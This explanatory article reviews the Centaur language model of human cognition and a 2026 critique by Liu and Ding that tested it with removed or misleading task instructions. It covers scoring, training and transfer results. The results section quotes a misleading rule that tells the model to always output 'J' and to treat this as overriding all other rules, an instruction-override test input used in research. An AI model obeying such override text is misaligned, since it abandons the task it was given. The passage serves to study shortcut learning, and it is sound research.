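# Does the Centaur model of human cognition understand its tasks? The 2025 Nature study and the tests that challenge it

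## What Centaur is and how its predictions are scored

Centaur is a large language model that researchers at Helmholtz Munich and other institutes trained further on records of psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) reported that it predicts people's choices in such experiments better than the models psychologists had built. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) removed the task instructions from four of the experiments, or replaced them with a misleading instruction, and found that Centaur still predicted well. They concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the tasks, which would weaken its makers' case that it is a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

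### One model for many tasks

Psychologists have long divided the mind into parts such as attention, memory and decision-making, and mostly study and model each separately. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Allen Newell argued that unified theories were "the only way" to bring the discipline's "increasing fund of knowledge under intellectual control". Binz, Akata and colleagues quote this passage as their motivation in *Centaur* (2024), the preprint of the Nature paper.

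Newell also set out criteria that a unified model should meet. In the supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Centaur's developers consider twelve of them and judge that the model meets nine. They leave self-awareness undecided and concede that Centaur does not explain how abilities develop in childhood or arose in evolution. Their only comment on the criterion "use (natural) language" is "No further elaboration is required." Liu and Ding's experiments cast doubt on whether Centaur meets that criterion.

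The Nature study compares Centaur with domain-specific cognitive models, which are small mathematical models that psychologists build to explain behaviour in one kind of task. They often have fewer than a dozen adjustable numbers. A famous example is prospect theory, published by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, which deals with choices between gambles. Binz and colleagues illustrate this kind of task with a choice between lottery N, which offers an 80% chance of 4 points and otherwise nothing, and lottery U, which pays 3 points for certain. N is worth more on average (3.2 points against 3), but the participant in the illustration chooses U.

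Prospect theory's explanation is that each extra point adds less subjective value than the one before. If the value of x points is the square root of x, N is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and U is worth 1.73, so U is worth more. To turn these values into probabilities, the model multiplies each one by a constant, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. With a constant of 5, the predicted probability of choosing U is about 66%. The version that Centaur was compared with has eight adjustable numbers, which set the shape of the value curve for gains and losses, the weight given to stated probabilities, and how consistently people pick the better option.

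Many experiments instead leave the payoffs for the participant to discover. For these, psychologists use reinforcement-learning models, in which an option's estimated value moves towards each new payoff. The simplest rule, named after Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, is

V(new) = V(old) + α × (r − V(old))

where V is the estimated value of the option just chosen, r is the payoff and α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. If V is 50, α is 0.5 and the option pays 84, the estimate rises to 67. The version in the comparison has one learning rate for payoffs above expectation and another for payoffs below it. It also has a term for the tendency to repeat the previous choice and a term for how often the person has chosen each option so far. Prospect theory has no place for learning from payoffs, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule has no place for stated odds, which is the fragmentation that Newell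 complained about.

Binz and colleagues used 14 baseline models, some of which contain little psychological theory. For memory tests such as digit span, the baseline is a table of how often people give each response for each correct answer, and for a grammar task it is a table of how often they give each response on each trial. The team fitted each baseline with one set of parameters for all the participants in its training data, rather than fitting each person separately.

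### Psych-101 and the form of its transcripts

The researchers used English text as a common format so that they could train one model on many tasks. Their data set, Psych-101, contains 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, or about 178 per participant. It runs to about 254 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The team selected experiments that had public trial-by-trial data, could be put into text without losing much information, and together covered a broad range of domains. They wrote the transcriptions by hand, kept the instructions as close to the original study as they could, simplified where they thought it appropriate, and limited each session to about 32,768 tokens.

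Much of the collection concerns learning and decision-making. It includes multi-armed bandits, where a participant chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, along with gambles, memory tests, category learning, and tasks in which one choice determines which choice comes next. Helmholtz Munich's announcement, *AI That Thinks Like Us*, also lists moral dilemmas. That fits poorly with the Nature paper, which tests Centaur on a moral decision-making experiment because the training data contained nothing of the sort. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants come disproportionately from Western, educated and rich societies, and that the format excludes experiments that cannot be expressed in words. A successor, Psych-201, appeared with *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). It has 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants and includes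 developmental and cross-cultural studies.

Each transcript covers one participant's whole session and has two parts, for which Liu and Ding supply the names. The task instruction tells the participant what the experiment is and what to do. The procedure text records the trials one by one: what appeared, what the participant chose and what resulted. Here is the beginning of a four-armed bandit session from Psych-101, shortened and reworded but with the participant's real choices and payoffs:

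```
TASK INSTRUCTION
There are four options: L, G, O and U.
Press a key to pick one. The payoff varies.
Try to collect as many points as possible.
```

PROCEDURE TEXT
Pressed <<L>>: 84 points.
Pressed <<G>>: 90 points.
Pressed <<O>>: 53 points.
Pressed <<U>>: 24 points.
Pressed <<G>>: 92 points.
Pressed <<
```

The double angle brackets enclose the human choices in every transcript. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, recommends the same format for prompts. After each opening pair of brackets, Centaur assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability assigned to the key the person pressed determines its score. The transcript then continues with the person's choice, even if Centaur gave another choice a higher probability, so each prediction is based on what the participant has actually done so far.

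A reader who saw only the procedure text above, without the instruction, would soon work out that there are four keys, that they give different numbers of points, and that this person is looking for the best one. Even the sequence of keys without the points helps predict the next choice. In the first 22 choices of this session, the participant repeated the previous key on 12 of 21 occasions. Random pressing among four keys would produce about five repetitions, so someone who always guessed "the same key again" would have done far better than chance without knowing what the keys were for.

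### How the makers trained Centaur

Centaur began as Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on a large amount of text. The model has about 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and training all of them takes many specialised processors. Binz and colleagues instead used quantized low-rank adaptation (QLoRA), which needs less computing power because it keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

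Centaur's developers first stored Llama's parameters in four-bit form, which limits each one to 16 levels, and kept them fixed during training. At half a byte each, the 70 billion parameters take up about 35 gigabytes, compared with 140 in the usual 16-bit format, so the training fitted on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

They then attached low-rank adapters to the linear layers of the network, the places where it multiplies its input by a large table of parameters. With an adapter in place, a layer computes

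Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the layer's input, Y is its output and W is the frozen table, with h rows and o columns. L₁ and L₂ are the new, trainable tables. L₁ has h rows and r columns, L₂ has r rows and o columns, and α scales the addition (it is unrelated to the learning rate above). The rank, r, is 8 in Centaur, so the adapter reduces the input to eight numbers before computing its addition to the output. For a square layer 8,192 units across, W has about 67 million entries and the two adapter tables together have about 131,000. Over the whole network, the adapters add 0.15% to the parameter count, on the order of 100 million numbers, and these are the only difference between Centaur and Llama.

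The team trained the model on 90% of the participants in each experiment and held out the other 10% for its main test. Training took one pass through the data, in batches of 32 transcripts, and lasted about five days. When the team trained it for longer, the model began to overfit. They also made a smaller version, Minitaur, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama. It does well on data similar to its training data but transfers less reliably to unfamiliar experiments.

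Language models ordinarily train by learning to predict every token of a text. Binz and colleagues instead counted prediction errors only on the tokens of human responses. Psych-101 has about 24 tokens for each choice, so where a choice is a single letter, the great majority of the text served only as input. Training adjusted the adapters only to raise the probability of what participants had done.

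Centaur was therefore trained to predict participants, not to follow instructions. These goals mostly coincide in the data because participants usually do as they are told, so using the instructions can improve a model's predictions. But the training rewarded correct predictions whichever part of the transcript they were based on. Commercial chatbots, by contrast, are also trained to follow users' requests. This extra training does not appear to make models better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues found that Nemotron, a version of Llama that another team had fine-tuned to follow instructions, predicted the participants in Psych-101 no better than plain Llama did. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* reports consistent results on the larger Psych-201.

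### Negative log-likelihood

Nearly every result in the dispute is a negative log-likelihood, or NLL. To compute it, one takes the probability that the model gave to each choice a person actually made, takes the natural logarithm, reverses the sign, and averages over all the choices:

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(cₜ)

N is the number of choices and p(cₜ) is the probability the model gave to choice number t before it was revealed. A lower NLL is better, and a model that was certain and right every time would score zero. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 to three choices. The three terms are 0.22, 0.69 and 0.11, and the NLL is their average, 0.34. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum, so confident mistakes raise the NLL sharply. When a response takes several tokens, such as "somewhat low", Binz and colleagues add up the terms within the response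 before averaging. Centaur was trained to minimise this same quantity, so its test scores measure how well it meets its training objective on participants who were not in the training data.

A model that assigns an equal probability of 1/k to each of k options scores ln k, which is the chance level. This is 0.693 for two options, 1.099 for three and 1.386 for four.

Raising e to the power −NLL converts an NLL into a typical probability per choice. The averages behind the headline comparison in Nature, 0.44 for Centaur and 0.56 for the domain-specific models, become 0.64 and 0.57. An NLL of 0.693 becomes 0.50, the same as a coin toss. The difference between models compounds over many choices. A model that kept up an NLL advantage of 0.12 over a session of 178 choices would assign the full sequence about two billion times the probability that its rival did.

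The typical probability is a geometric mean, not the share of choices the model gets right. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur predicted behaviour with up to 64% accuracy across a series of experiments. The 64% accuracy figure in the Nature paper comes from one separate test, which used four economic games, and its similarity to the 0.64 above is a coincidence.

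Raw NLLs are also a poor way to compare tasks. The preprint gives Centaur an NLL of 0.54 on a category-learning task with two possible answers and 0.70 on the four-armed bandit. Random guessing would score 0.693 on the category task and 1.386 on the bandit, so Centaur improves on chance by more on the bandit, even though its NLL there is higher. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the chance level, (ln k − NLL) / ln k, where k is the number of possible answers. The result is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Centaur scores about 0.22 on the category task and 0.49 on the bandit. The correction needs a fixed list of possible answers, so the paper leaves out 3 of its 18 experiments that don't have one.

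A score of ln k is easy to beat. Suppose people press the left key 90% of the time in a two-key experiment. A model with no access to what was on the screen could always give "left" a probability of 0.9. Its NLL would be 0.33, less than half the chance level, even though it would have learned only how often participants press left and not why.

### Shortcuts, overfitting and ablation

The left-key model uses a shortcut, which is a statistical regularity that lets a model predict well without the information the task is meant to test. Liu and Ding give the example of multiple-choice reading tests, where "all of the above" is often the right answer. Language models fine-tuned on such tests develop a strong bias towards that option and select it even when it is wrong. Liu and Ding suggest that a similar cue in a sequence of human choices could be whether people tend to repeat their last response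 or alternate.

A model is overfitted when it has learned features peculiar to its training data, so it performs worse on data that lack them. If a model had memorised the habits of individual participants in Psych-101, for example, its score would drop on new participants. Testing on held-out participants is meant to expose this, but it is much less useful for detecting a shortcut, because a habit that most people share is as common among the held-out 10% as among the rest. If 90% of new participants also press the left key, a model that always predicts the left key will still score well.

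The literature on Centaur does not always distinguish shortcut learning from overfitting. Liu and Ding describe high scores that come from exploiting statistical cues as sometimes "the consequence of overfitting", and Live Science treats the two as the same thing. Ding explained in an email to the magazine that when training and test samples share the same shortcuts, a test on new samples can miss the problem and overrate the model. The terms do overlap. A regularity that exists only because of how somebody assembled a data set is a shortcut, and relying on it becomes overfitting in the strict sense once the model is applied to data without it. A tendency to repeat one's last choice is different, because it may well appear in new people and new experiments.

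Shortcuts are also harder to define for Centaur than for a model taking a reading test. A reading test has correct answers, and a model that reaches them without the passage has taken a shortcut. Centaur has to predict whatever the person did, sensible or not, so if people tend to repeat their choices, a good model should predict that they will. The Rescorla–Wagner baseline includes a term for this. Critics therefore have to argue more narrowly that such habits account for Centaur's success in tasks psychologists use to study how people respond to the stimuli, payoffs and instructions.

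A score on intact transcripts cannot settle this, because all the sources of information are present. Researchers usually address this problem with ablation, which means removing one part of a model's input and measuring how much worse its predictions get. If the NLL rises to ln k, the model had no other way of predicting the choice. If the NLL barely changes, either the model made little use of the missing part or it could recover the same information from what was left. In a Psych-101 transcript, for example, researchers can delete the task instruction and keep the procedure text, as Liu and Ding did, or delete everything except the choice history.

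## Predicting new people and new experiments

The evidence for Centaur comes mainly from prediction tests at increasing distances from its training data. Binz and colleagues began with new participants in familiar experiments. They then tried a familiar task with a new story, a task with an extra option, and a subject that Psych-101 does not cover. These are the average NLLs, with the score of random guessing where the number of options is fixed:

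| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | varies |
| Two-step task, magic-carpet story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Maggie's farm (three-armed bandit) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Law-school logic items | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | not fixed |

### New participants in familiar experiments

The main test used the 10% of participants whom the team had kept out of training, and covered only experiments that had a baseline model. Across 992,867 choices, Centaur predicted better than Llama in every experiment and better than the domain-specific cognitive models in all but one. The team also looked for signs that Llama had memorised the experiments from its original training text, which would have given both language models an unfair advantage, and found none.

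An 8-billion-parameter Llama with no fine-tuning predicted human behaviour about as well as the cognitive models did. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, by Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet, scores predictions on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction). Over 34 experiments, the cognitive models averaged 0.30, Llama 0.32 and Centaur 0.47. Centaur therefore had much of its predictive ability before it was trained on any psychology experiments.

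Centaur's margin over the cognitive models varies widely. On a task in which people judge a quantity from several cues, Centaur's NLL was 1.12 and the cognitive model's was 1.92. On a simple reward-learning task, the scores were 0.49 and 0.50. Centaur appears to have lost only on the grammar task, where it scored 1.44 and the baseline, which is just a table of response frequencies, scored 1.41. Some of Centaur's large wins were over weak models. In a two-choice "gardening" task, the cognitive model scored 0.91, which is worse than random guessing.

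Centaur also had an advantage because the team fitted the baselines with one set of parameters for everybody. A model of gambling fitted this way predicts the same choice for a cautious person as for a bold one. Centaur can pick up the difference from the person's earlier choices in the transcript.

Binz and colleagues tested how much Centaur relies on a person's earlier choices in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between smaller, sooner and larger, later payments. They estimated the noise ceiling, the best prediction possible given the random variation in people's choices, and Centaur exceeded it in both experiments. That can happen because the standard estimate ignores the order of the trials, while Centaur's prompt includes everything the person did before. The researchers then gave Centaur each choice in a separate prompt, without the earlier ones. Its performance fell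 to about half of the noise ceiling, no better than that of the cognitive models.

In these two experiments, Centaur predicted better than the baselines because it used people's earlier choices, which the baselines, as fitted, could not use. That is not necessarily a fault, since a psychologist who had watched someone turn down ten risky gambles would also predict that they would turn down the eleventh. But Centaur's lead does not show that it has a better account of how people weigh a gamble.

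The scores themselves are reliable. Oh and Gobet reran the published Centaur model with newer software, and across 46 experiments their NLLs correlated with the originals at 0.994 and were typically 0.006 higher.

### Why the p-values say little

For the comparison with Llama, Binz and colleagues report t = −144.22 and P ≤ 0.0001. With so many choices, almost any difference would have produced a P that small. For two sets of n scores each, the size of the t statistic is

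t = d × √(n/2)

where d is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. With n at 992,867, the square root is about 705. A d of 0.006 would have been enough for P ≤ 0.0001, and that corresponds to a difference in NLL of about 0.004. The test also treats every choice as a separate piece of evidence, although all of them came from roughly 6,000 people, and choices by the same person tend to resemble one another.

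The effect sizes are more informative. They were 0.20 against Llama and 0.18 against the cognitive models, and psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. That label slightly understates the improvement. Some human choices are nearly certain and others are close to a coin toss, so scores vary widely from choice to choice under any model. This variation lowers d, which is the average difference in scores divided by their standard deviation. Fine-tuning raised the typical probability Llama gave to each human choice from 0.56 to 0.64, a modest improvement that appeared in every experiment.

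### New stories, new structures and a new subject

In the two-step task, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes flies to the other ship's planet. The participant then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who may hand over treasure. Psychologists use the task to see whether people plan with a mental map of which ship goes where or just repeat whatever last led to treasure. Psych-101 includes several experiments with the spaceship story. For the first transfer test, Binz and colleagues used 9,702 choices from a study that replaced the spaceships with magic carpets.

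This test is the closest to the training data, because it changes the story but not the structure of the task. Centaur's advantage over Llama was about as large as on the familiar experiments, so what it learned does not depend on the spaceship wording. But a model that ignored the story and followed only the choices and payoffs would also have passed this test.

The second test used 510,154 choices from Maggie's farm, which adds a third option to a two-armed bandit called the horizon task. Psych-101 has five data sets from the horizon task and several bandits with four or more options, but none with three, so the new number lies between familiar ones. Centaur scored 0.42, which is far better than chance, while the cognitive model scored 0.98, barely better than chance.

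The size of that gap is partly due to the design. The team took the cognitive model's parameters from the most similar training experiment, which was the horizon task for Maggie's farm and a spaceship experiment for the magic carpets. That makes the comparison a reasonable test of transfer. But a psychologist who wanted to explain behaviour on Maggie's farm would fit the model to data from Maggie's farm, and we can't tell from the 0.98 how well the model would then do.

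The third test covered logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101, although the collection includes problems in probabilistic and causal reasoning. Participants had answered items based on the Law School Admission Test. The researchers had no cognitive model to compare with Centaur, because no training experiment was similar enough to supply the parameters. Centaur improved on Llama's score, from 1.92 to 1.65, with an effect size of d = 0.23.

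This test is the furthest of the three from the training data, but it is closer than the paper's phrase "entirely new domain" suggests. The logic data and the grammar task in Psych-101 both come from a 2021 publication by Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths on how well people judge their own performance. In the grammar task, participants answered questions with five options and also gave numerical estimates of how well they had done. If the logic transcripts have the same layout, some of Centaur's gain may come from having learned how people fill in such estimates. The mixture would also make the raw score of 1.65 hard to interpret, because a question with five options has a chance level of 1.61 and a free numerical answer has none. The comparison with Llama is therefore more useful than the raw score.

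Binz and colleagues ran six more tests on tasks outside Psych-101 and report that Centaur captured behaviour robustly in all of them. Its advantage over Llama was statistically significant in five. Assuming that these tests are of the same kind as the main one, the formula above turns their t statistics into effect sizes, which differ widely:

- about 0.49 for moral dilemmas involving vehicles
- between 0.19 and 0.27 for economic games and for two learning tasks with naturalistic material
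- about 0.06 for a study of everyday behaviour
- about 0.03 for a long sequential decision task, which was the one without a significant difference (P = 0.144)

Fine-tuning made almost no difference on two of the six tasks. For one of them, the study of everyday behaviour, the difference still has a P value below 0.0001 because the study contains about 78,000 responses.

### Response times and brain activity

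Centaur was trained only on people's choices, so Binz and colleagues also tested whether it could help predict how quickly they responded. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when the choice is more uncertain. Entropy, the usual measure of that uncertainty, is higher when a model gives two options equal probabilities than when it gives them 90% and 10%. The team used a statistical model to predict nearly four million response times in Psych-101 from the entropy of each model's choice predictions. The statistical model accounted for 87% of the variance with Centaur's entropies, 77% with those of the cognitive models and 75% with Llama's.

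These percentages include stable differences, such as some people being slower than others, which the statistical model estimates separately, so only the gaps between the percentages reflect the quality of the predictions. The four million response times are about four times the number of choices in the main test, so most of them must come from people whose choices Centaur had trained on.

The first brain-imaging test used scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task, with either the magic-carpet story or an abstract one. The researchers recorded Centaur's internal activity as it processed the same trials, then fitted a regression from that activity to the activity of each brain region in two blocks of scans and tested it on a third. Centaur's activity predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer they compared. The best-predicted region was the left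 motor cortex, which controls the hand participants used to press the keys. Binz and colleagues suggest that the result may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts choices.

A second test used scans of five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences, mainly to check that fine-tuning had not damaged the match between Llama's internal activity and the brain's. Centaur's correlations were higher than Llama's by an average of 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013, P = 0.045), but the difference was not significant at any single layer. The fine-tuning did no visible harm, but this result is very weak evidence that it made the model more like a brain.

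### Psych-201 and the smaller models

Psych-201 allowed a wider test of transfer. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* reports an average improvement of d = 0.28 on tasks that were not in Centaur's training data. The standard error is 0.10, so the plausible range is roughly 0.08 to 0.48. For comparison, the same paper finds that training a model to follow instructions makes its predictions of people slightly worse, by an average d of 0.11.

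The result is broader than the Nature tests but overlaps with them. The paper lists more than a hundred studies that Psych-201 adds to Psych-101, including all nine of the Nature paper's transfer tests. The list also includes at least four other versions of the two-step task and many bandit tasks. An average over these studies depends partly on how many of them closely resemble the training experiments.

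Oh and Gobet tested how much this ability depends on Centaur's size. They fine-tuned fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, and focused on eight that could process transcripts of the same length, five based on Alibaba's Qwen3 and three on Llama. Size made little difference on held-out participants. The eight models' average NLLs ranged from 0.509 to 0.537, and Centaur scored 0.524 on the same tasks. (These averages are higher than the Nature paper's 0.44 because they weight every task equally, whereas the Nature average weights every choice equally.) The smallest Qwen3 model has less than a hundredth of Centaur's parameters, yet fine-tuning lowered its NLL from 0.731 to 0.528.

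More data of the same kind would not have helped much either. Doubling the training data from half of Psych-101 to all of it improved the largest model by only 0.008. The scores fit two explanations. These models may all have reached the limit set by the randomness of human choices, or they may all have captured the same regularities, which even a small model can learn.

The eight models were much further apart on 18 new experiments from Psych-201, where they ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Size mattered least on tasks close to the training data. On the scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on four new bandit tasks, but between 0.14 and 0.49 on seven miscellaneous tasks, which included language, arithmetic and tests of attention. On the arithmetic task, all eight stayed near the chance level of 0.69, with NLLs from 0.66 to 0.72, while Centaur reached 0.55. Larger models are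 better at arithmetic, which helps them predict people's answers because those answers are usually correct.

Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models predicted the new experiments better than a Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, which scored 0.869. This seems to contradict the finding that Centaur improves on new tasks. But it mostly compares small fine-tuned models with a larger untuned one. Oh and Gobet's appendix also compares each of the eight main models with its own base model, and every one of them improved:

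| Base model | NLL before fine-tuning | NLL after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The average gain is about 0.10, compared with 0.19 on held-out participants in the experiments used for training. Both papers therefore find that training on Psych-101 helps with new experiments. Oh and Gobet add that a larger base model also helps, and that a small model's lack of size can outweigh the benefit of fine-tuning. The appendix has no base scores for the other six models or for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so it does not show how much Centaur gained on these 18 experiments.

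Fine-tuning did not improve results on every task. On the Stroop task, a test of attention, it raised the NLL of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 0.28 to 0.63. The count of three out of fourteen also depends on the measure. Three of the 18 experiments ask for free numerical answers, which have high NLLs and weigh heavily in the average. The corrected scale from 0 to 1 leaves these experiments out, and on it five fine-tuned models are ahead of the untuned Qwen3. Centaur's raw average of 0.82 is worse than that of three of the smaller models, but it ranks first on the corrected scale, with 0.46.

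A separate team has found transfer with different data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments. On unseen studies, their best model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than its base model's. When Oh and Gobet tried this model on Psych-101, it did very badly, with an average NLL of 8.65. It had been trained to predict how a person with a given age, income and politics would answer a single question, whereas Psych-101 requires a model to follow one person through a long series of trials. Training on human data therefore improved predictions for new studies, but in this case the improvement did not extend to a different kind of prediction.

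### What new data have in common with old data

*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), a paper on how people understand computer code, takes the Nature results to show that Centaur can "transfer behavioral regularities across tasks". The results support that but don't identify the regularities. People tend to return to an option that has just given a high reward. They do so in two-armed bandits, on Maggie's farm and in the two-step task, whether its story is about spaceships or carpets. A model that had learned little besides this tendency would predict choices better in all these tasks without using the instructions.

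Some of Centaur's improvement over Llama may come from learning the answer format rather than human behaviour. Psych-201 uses the same double brackets as Psych-101, and Centaur was trained on millions of examples of what goes inside them. Llama has to infer from the transcript which answers are possible and how confident to be, and it sometimes does this badly. In the experiment on choosing between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, it scored 0.73, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving the two keys equal probabilities. The same problem appears on new tasks. On a language task with a chance level of 1.39, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 1.85 and fine-tuning lowered this to 1.07, so part of the gain came from no longer being worse than chance.

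This objection is weaker against the comparison with the cognitive models, which have the possible answers built in. It also cannot explain scores well above chance, such as Centaur's on Maggie's farm. Those scores require information about what the person is likely to do next, and the transcript contains it in several places. In all the tests described here, Centaur received the person's real choices up to that point, whereas in an open-loop simulation it has to continue from its own choices. It also received an instruction that matched the trials. When carpets replaced the spaceships, both the instruction and the trial record changed, and the human choices came from people who had read the carpet story. A model that relied on the trial record alone could therefore have scored about as well as one that used the instruction.

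## Removing or contradicting the task instructions

Liu and Ding removed the task instruction, or replaced it with a false one, to find out how much Centaur's success depended on the instruction. Their paper is a four-page Perspective, a format for comment and argument, in *National Science Open*. They submitted it on 16 September 2025, less than three months after the Nature paper appeared. The journal put it online on 11 December, ahead of its first issue of 2026.

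### Half-question tests in language research

The method is older than Centaur and comes from work on natural language inference, a standard test of whether software understands sentences. The software receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", "There are animals outdoors" follows from it and "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it. Answering properly requires reading the premise.

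Two teams independently found that software could often choose the right label from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses, using only which words and pairs of neighbouring words occurred. On SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

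The clues came from the crowd workers who wrote the sentences. Each worker received a premise, taken from a photo caption, and had to invent one hypothesis for each label. Many used the same shortcuts, writing contradictions with words such as "nobody" and "never" and neutral sentences by adding a purpose, as in puppies that run "to catch a stick", which also made these sentences longer. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

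Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten data sets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, their model beat the rule of always choosing the most common label. It scored 69% on SNLI, and on one of the six it also beat the best published result, 87% to 81%. On the remaining four, it did no better than the rule.

The data set with the 87% score includes hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which most people would guess to be true without seeing a premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such background knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language. They are more concerned about models that rely instead on statistical irregularities in the data.

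Even when the data contain a clue, a model that sees the whole question may not rely on it. To check whether models did, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test pairs into easy ones, which their classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. They then tested three leading models that read both sentences. The best scored 93% on the easy pairs and 73% on the hard ones. The clues had apparently inflated its overall score of 87%, but it still did much better than guessing on the hard pairs, presumably because it made some use of the premise.

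Both teams trained new models on the incomplete input. Liu and Ding instead took the finished Centaur and removed part of its input only when they tested it. This is a more direct way to study Centaur itself, but every transcript in its training had an instruction, so some of any drop in its scores could come from the unfamiliar format.

### Three altered inputs

Liu and Ding illustrate the design with a garden-planting task from Psych-101. The original input looks roughly like this, in shortened and reworded form:

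The task instructions are to plant trees in a North and a South garden, pressing I to accept a tree or J to reject it, and to learn which trees grow best in each garden.

PROCEDURE TEXT
Leafiness 4, branchiness 1, North garden.
Pressed <<J>>: 0 points.
Accepting would have earned 50 points.
```

In the instruction-free condition, the researchers deleted the instruction but kept the procedure text. In the context-free condition, they deleted both and kept only the choice tokens, so Centaur received a string of key presses in double brackets, with no mention of trees, gardens or points.

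For the misleading condition, they kept the procedure text and put a new rule in front of it: "You must always output the character J when you see the token '<<'". They also told the model that nothing before or after the brackets mattered, to ignore meaning and grammar, and that this rule overrode all others. Since the opening brackets come before every choice, a model that followed the rule would predict J on every trial, which in the garden task means rejecting every tree.

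In an earlier study, Xie and Zhu removed the crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still did much better than the cognitive models. Centaur might have inferred the task from the rest of the instructions and the procedure text. Liu and Ding wanted stronger manipulations, so they deleted the instructions completely. They wrote the misleading rule to keep Centaur from inferring the missing instructions.

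### The four tasks

They ran the three conditions on four tasks:

- **Spatially correlated multi-armed bandit.** Participants search for high payoffs among 30 options, and neighbouring options pay similar amounts.
- **Multiple-cue judgement.** Participants estimate a quantity from several pieces of information.
- **Garden task.** Participants learn which trees to accept in which garden.
- **Multi-task reinforcement learning.** Participants collect rewards in a series of tasks that share one environment but differ in what each reward is worth.

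Liu and Ding chose these tasks because Centaur "best captures human behavior" on them. They probably meant the tasks where it most outperforms the cognitive models. Its raw NLL on the bandit task is 1.83, much higher than on many other tasks in Psych-101, but the cognitive model's is 2.76.

Choosing tasks this way makes sense because if Centaur understands any of its tasks, it should understand the ones it predicts best. But the choice also makes it easier for Centaur to keep outperforming the cognitive models after losing information. On the simple reward-learning task, where Centaur scored 0.49 and the cognitive model 0.50, almost any drop in accuracy would have made Centaur the worse predictor. The four tasks are also a small part of the collection. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* counts 38 tasks in Psych-101 for which the Nature team published a cognitive model's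 score.

### What a model that understands should do

Liu and Ding predicted that if Centaur truly understood and followed the tasks, its NLL would be near chance and worse than that of the cognitive models, both when the instruction was removed and when only the choice tokens remained. Given the misleading rule, it would always answer J, and its predictions would differ greatly from people's choices.

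Their measure was the gap between the two NLLs:

D = NLL(cognitive model) − NLL(Centaur)

A positive D means that Centaur predicts better. (The paper's text describes the subtraction the other way round, but the label on its figure, "difference in log-likelihood", gives the sign used here.)

Obeying the J rule would be very costly. Suppose a participant in the garden task accepts half of the trees, and the model gives J a probability of 0.99 every time. When the participant presses J, the model loses only 0.01, but when the participant presses I it loses 4.61. Its NLL would be

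0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 4.61 = 2.31

Random guessing would score 0.69, and the cognitive model scored 0.91 on this task. Even if the participant rejected four trees out of five, the obedient model would score 0.93.

The other two predictions conflict on the garden task, where the cognitive model does worse than random guessing. A Centaur that had dropped to chance level would therefore do better than the cognitive model, with a D of 0.22, and could not meet both of Liu and Ding's criteria.

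### Results

Centaur met none of the predictions across the board. With no instruction or with the misleading one, it beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the choice tokens, it beat them on two. The first row of the table uses the results of the Nature study:

| What Centaur received | Ahead of the cognitive model | Ahead of Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Intact input | 4 of 4 tasks | 4 of 4 tasks |
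| Procedure text only | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| J rule and procedure text | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Choice tokens only | 2 of 4 | not stated in the text |

Llama has one advantage in the comparison with Centaur. The abstract of the preprint version by Liu and Ding states that Llama received the correct instructions, while Centaur received none or a false one.

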